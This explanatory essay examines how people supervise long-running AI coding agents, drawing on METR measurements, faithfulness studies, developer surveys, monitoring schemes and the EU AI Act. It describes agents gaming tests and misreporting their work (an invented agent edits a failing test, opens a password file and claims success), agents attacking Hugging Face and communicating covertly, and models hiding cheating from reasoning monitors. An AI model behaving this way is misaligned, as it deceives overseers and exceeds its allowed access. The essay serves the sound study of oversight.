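METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

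A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times the speed, a 27-hour task would take about five and a half hours. If the agent acted every 20 seconds, its supervisor would have about 970 actions to check. Spending 15 seconds on each would take about four hours, so one person could keep up with one such agent but not two.

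Skipping the check is risky because an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Running the task again may not reveal the failure, since both runs may contain the same mistake. A GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of roughly two hours always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people about that long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also do worse on messier work than on METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring.

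### One coding task and five things to inspect

An online shop has been charging some customers twice. A developer asks an agent to fix the fault and goes home. In this invented example, the developer can open five things the next morning:

| | What it contains | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the cause, correct it, run all the tests | The agent, before starting |
| Reasoning text | "The payment service retries after a timeout. One test looks outdated." | The agent, while working |
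| Tool calls | 640 commands and their results, including one that opened a file of live passwords | The program that runs the agent |
| File changes | Four new lines in the payment code, and a test that now expects two charges instead of one | Version-control software |
| Final summary | "Fixed the double charge. All 214 tests pass." | The agent, at the end |

The shop will still charge customers twice. All 214 tests pass only because the agent changed the one that would have failed. Nothing in the plan indicates this, but the developer can see it in the file changes by checking the tests as well as the payment code. Only the tool calls show that the agent opened the password file, because reading a file leaves no trace in the finished code.

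Logs of tool calls and file changes deserve more trust than the agent's own account in its plan, reasoning and summary, as long as the agent cannot edit the logs. The logs can still be incomplete. If a command starts another program, for instance, they may show the command but not everything the program did.

The records also can't show why the agent changed the test. It may have misread the shop's rules, or it may have changed the test so that it would pass. The developer should reject the change in either case, then write clearer instructions if the agent misread the rules, or review its earlier work if it altered the test to get a pass.

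Investigators faced this difficulty on a far larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR was more cautious about their motive, reporting that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

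### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

Many language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. To test whether these steps are faithful, researchers most often ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

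Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in their 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints they relied on was often below 20%. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result as part of extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

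A rate that low makes clean reasoning weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Imagine that an agent takes an improper shortcut in 10% of its tasks and admits it in a fifth of those. If the supervisor reads the reasoning and finds no admission, the probability of a shortcut is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8%.

Reading the whole text and finding no admission lowers the probability that the run is bad only from 10% to 8%. If honest runs never contained an admission, finding one would prove that the run was bad. Reading the reasoning is therefore much better for catching some bad runs than for confirming that the rest are good.

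The hint test may be harsher than ordinary supervision, because a hint lets the model answer without reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which information passes from the prompt through the written steps to the answer, from cases where a hint affects the answer directly and the steps make no difference.

Other experiments test whether the written steps matter by cutting the reasoning short, removing a step or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors and concludes that the influence of the written steps depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies with a similar finding, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after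 they had settled on an answer.

This is moderately good news for supervising long tasks. An agent that spends hours tracing a payment fault probably needs its notes, so the notes should reflect the main steps. But the decision to change a test is short enough that the agent could make it without writing down the reason. A model may also invent its reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given.

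A supervisor who reads only an agent's final summary may get a less faithful account than the agent's notes would give. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models' internal reasoning seemed more faithful than the text they showed to users.

Software agents have one advantage over ships and drones because a developer can restore the original files and run the task again. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test in which researchers change the factor identified as decisive in the model's reasoning, run the model again, and check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the shop's agent wrote that it changed the test because an old manual mentions two charges, the developer could delete that line from the manual and rerun the task. If the agent still changed the test, it probably had another reason. The developer would need several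 runs, since the same agent can behave differently each time.

### What developers read before they approve

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, which puts the developer in the loop. Developers can instead turn on automatic approval and watch the agent work, which moves them onto the loop.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers put most of their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan with the agent before it ran, and reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched it work. One reason may be that intervening was awkward. When a developer tried to redirect an agent halfway through, it did not get back on track, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

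Several developers trusted the plan to show what the agent had done, so they reviewed it instead of the agent's steps. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Either shortcut would have led them to accept the faulty payment code, because its plan was sensible and every test passed.

The interviews also suggest that people may trust an agent most when they are least able to check it. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results were similar. Agreement is useful only if the agents make different mistakes. A second battery's report was weak confirmation in the F/A-18 shootdown for the same reason.

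These habits were less risky because the developers split their work into small pieces, which left an agent little room to depart from its plan. One developer, whose colleagues depended on the code, read every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place before agents could do several days' work in one run. A plan for a task that long covers far more steps and is a worse substitute for checking them.

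*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% often did so for at least one of the seven types.

Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so in the shop's position, most would probably never have learned that the agent had opened the passwords.

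Approving an agent's request without reading it can seem reasonable each time. If one request in 200 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, a developer spends 100 minutes reading for every harmful request they find. People who see many harmless requests gradually pay less attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Sending fewer requests would help, but only if the software can identify which ones matter.

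Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents reported less careful review than those who had not. Of those who had heard of one, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did.

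The survey doesn't show why these patterns occur. Some developers may run their agents on isolated computers, where a bad command does little damage. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondents had finished too quickly.

Developers who inspected file changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to personal data. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people check more closely when they have something concrete to look at. In the same survey, 41% said that agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken, so developers have good reason to look at the file changes before trusting the summary.

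### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to do it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human supervision of agents gets worse over time. Agents produce more material than a person can review, so supervisors take shortcuts. Supervisors also slowly lose the skill they need to spot errors, an example of the irony of automation.

Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate software agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next generation harder to supervise.

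The parts of this argument rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence cited | From software agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors approve by habit and use shortcuts | Interviews with developers, company documents, personal accounts | Yes |
| People who only monitor lose track of the situation | Automation research from 1983 onwards, including work on uncrewed vehicles | No |
| Regular use of AI weakens skills | Studies of doctors using AI in colonoscopies and of people writing essays with a chatbot | No |
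| Agents sometimes conceal failures | Tests published in 2026 | Yes |
| Careless approvals train agents to weaken oversight | Comparison with chatbots that flatter their users | No |

The central claim, that supervising software agents makes people worse at it, therefore depends mostly on research into other systems. None of the studies in the third row followed developers who supervise agents. The interview study, which Passi also co-wrote, covers a single point in time, so it can't distinguish lost skill from a sensible wish to save effort. Researchers could test the claim by asking developers to find planted errors without help, before and after several months of heavy agent use, and comparing their results with those of developers who rarely used agents.

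The claim is still plausible, because people lose skills they do not practise, and software is unlikely to be an exception. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were worried about losing their understanding of the code.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for those that use them.

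- **Deliberate friction.** Supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's proposal, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The shop's developer might have written "one charge per order" and then noticed that the test expected two.
- **Better interfaces.** The agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of interrupting for each one. Software checks whatever needs no human judgement.
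- **Rotation and rest.** People take breaks, switch between tasks, and share the supervision of long or risky jobs.
- **Practice.** Supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. A supervisor who misses too many could take a break or retrain. This would directly measure what people could only report about themselves in the surveys, but employers could use the same data to judge staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that add friction to make them think harder.

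These remedies have support from other fields, but Mitchell and colleagues leave much of the testing with software agents to future research. They expect better explanations to solve only part of the problem. An explanation can be wrong, and a supervisor who reads it first may find it harder to form an independent view. The control-station experiments support that caution, since extra information often made people more willing to accept advice but did not help them reject it when it was bad.

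### Letting software choose what people read

A second program can read all of an agent's output and pass the suspicious parts to a person, who may not need to read everything. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a case in which this worked. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

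METR also uses selective review when it measures time horizons. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may contain cheating, and several people then check the flagged ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 30 involve cheating. A monitor flags 27 of these and, by mistake, 5% of the 970 honest runs. People then have about 76 runs to read instead of 1,000 and can find 90% of the cheating, which is more than a supervisor could find in the same time without the monitor.

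The three missed cases are harder to deal with because they are somewhere among 924 runs that nobody has any reason to open. If staff read 100 of those runs at random, they would have only a 29% chance of finding at least one. An organisation could go for months without learning what kind of cheating its monitor misses. METR's report gives the number of detections only as "many", and a count of detections alone can't be used to work out how many cases the monitor missed.

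A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also relies on that reasoning being honest, and training can make it less so. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports an experiment where one model checked another's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers put too much training pressure on the reasoning, the agent learned to cheat without revealing its intention. Monitors should therefore check tool calls and file changes as well. A simple program could have flagged the shop's altered test and the opened password file without reading the reasoning.

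Experienced users may already be moving towards selective supervision on their own. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may still be supervising, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

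Many developers also want this. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 respondents preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two more preferred to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. The shop's payment code would qualify, but an agent that had classed the change as a minor test repair might not have checked in.

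Mitchell and colleagues also list automated checks and "guardian agents" that watch for signs of a failing supervisor. They differ from the optimists mainly in thinking that people who review only what software selects will still need protected time, practice and a reason to disagree. That seems right for the hardest cases, because a monitor sends reviewers exactly the runs that a simple rule could not settle.

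### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14, the people in charge must be able to:

- monitor the system for anomalies
- stay alert to automation bias and overreliance
- interpret its output
- intervene in its operation
- disregard, override or reverse what it produces

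Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, whether or not they are agents. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that repairs an online shop's code, but it could cover one built into a high-risk system.

For a software agent, some of these abilities are easy to provide. A supervisor can intervene with a stop button and reverse most changes with a copy of the original files, though neither can undo the leak of a password. Interpreting the output is harder if the agent's stated reasoning is unfaithful, and spotting anomalies is harder still when there are 970 actions to check. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what supervisors must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision.

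The duty to stay alert to automation bias shows the difficulty best, because a training course on the risks may not be enough to meet it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who already knew of incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who did not. A company could get better evidence by planting errors to see whether its supervisors catch mistakes during ordinary work.
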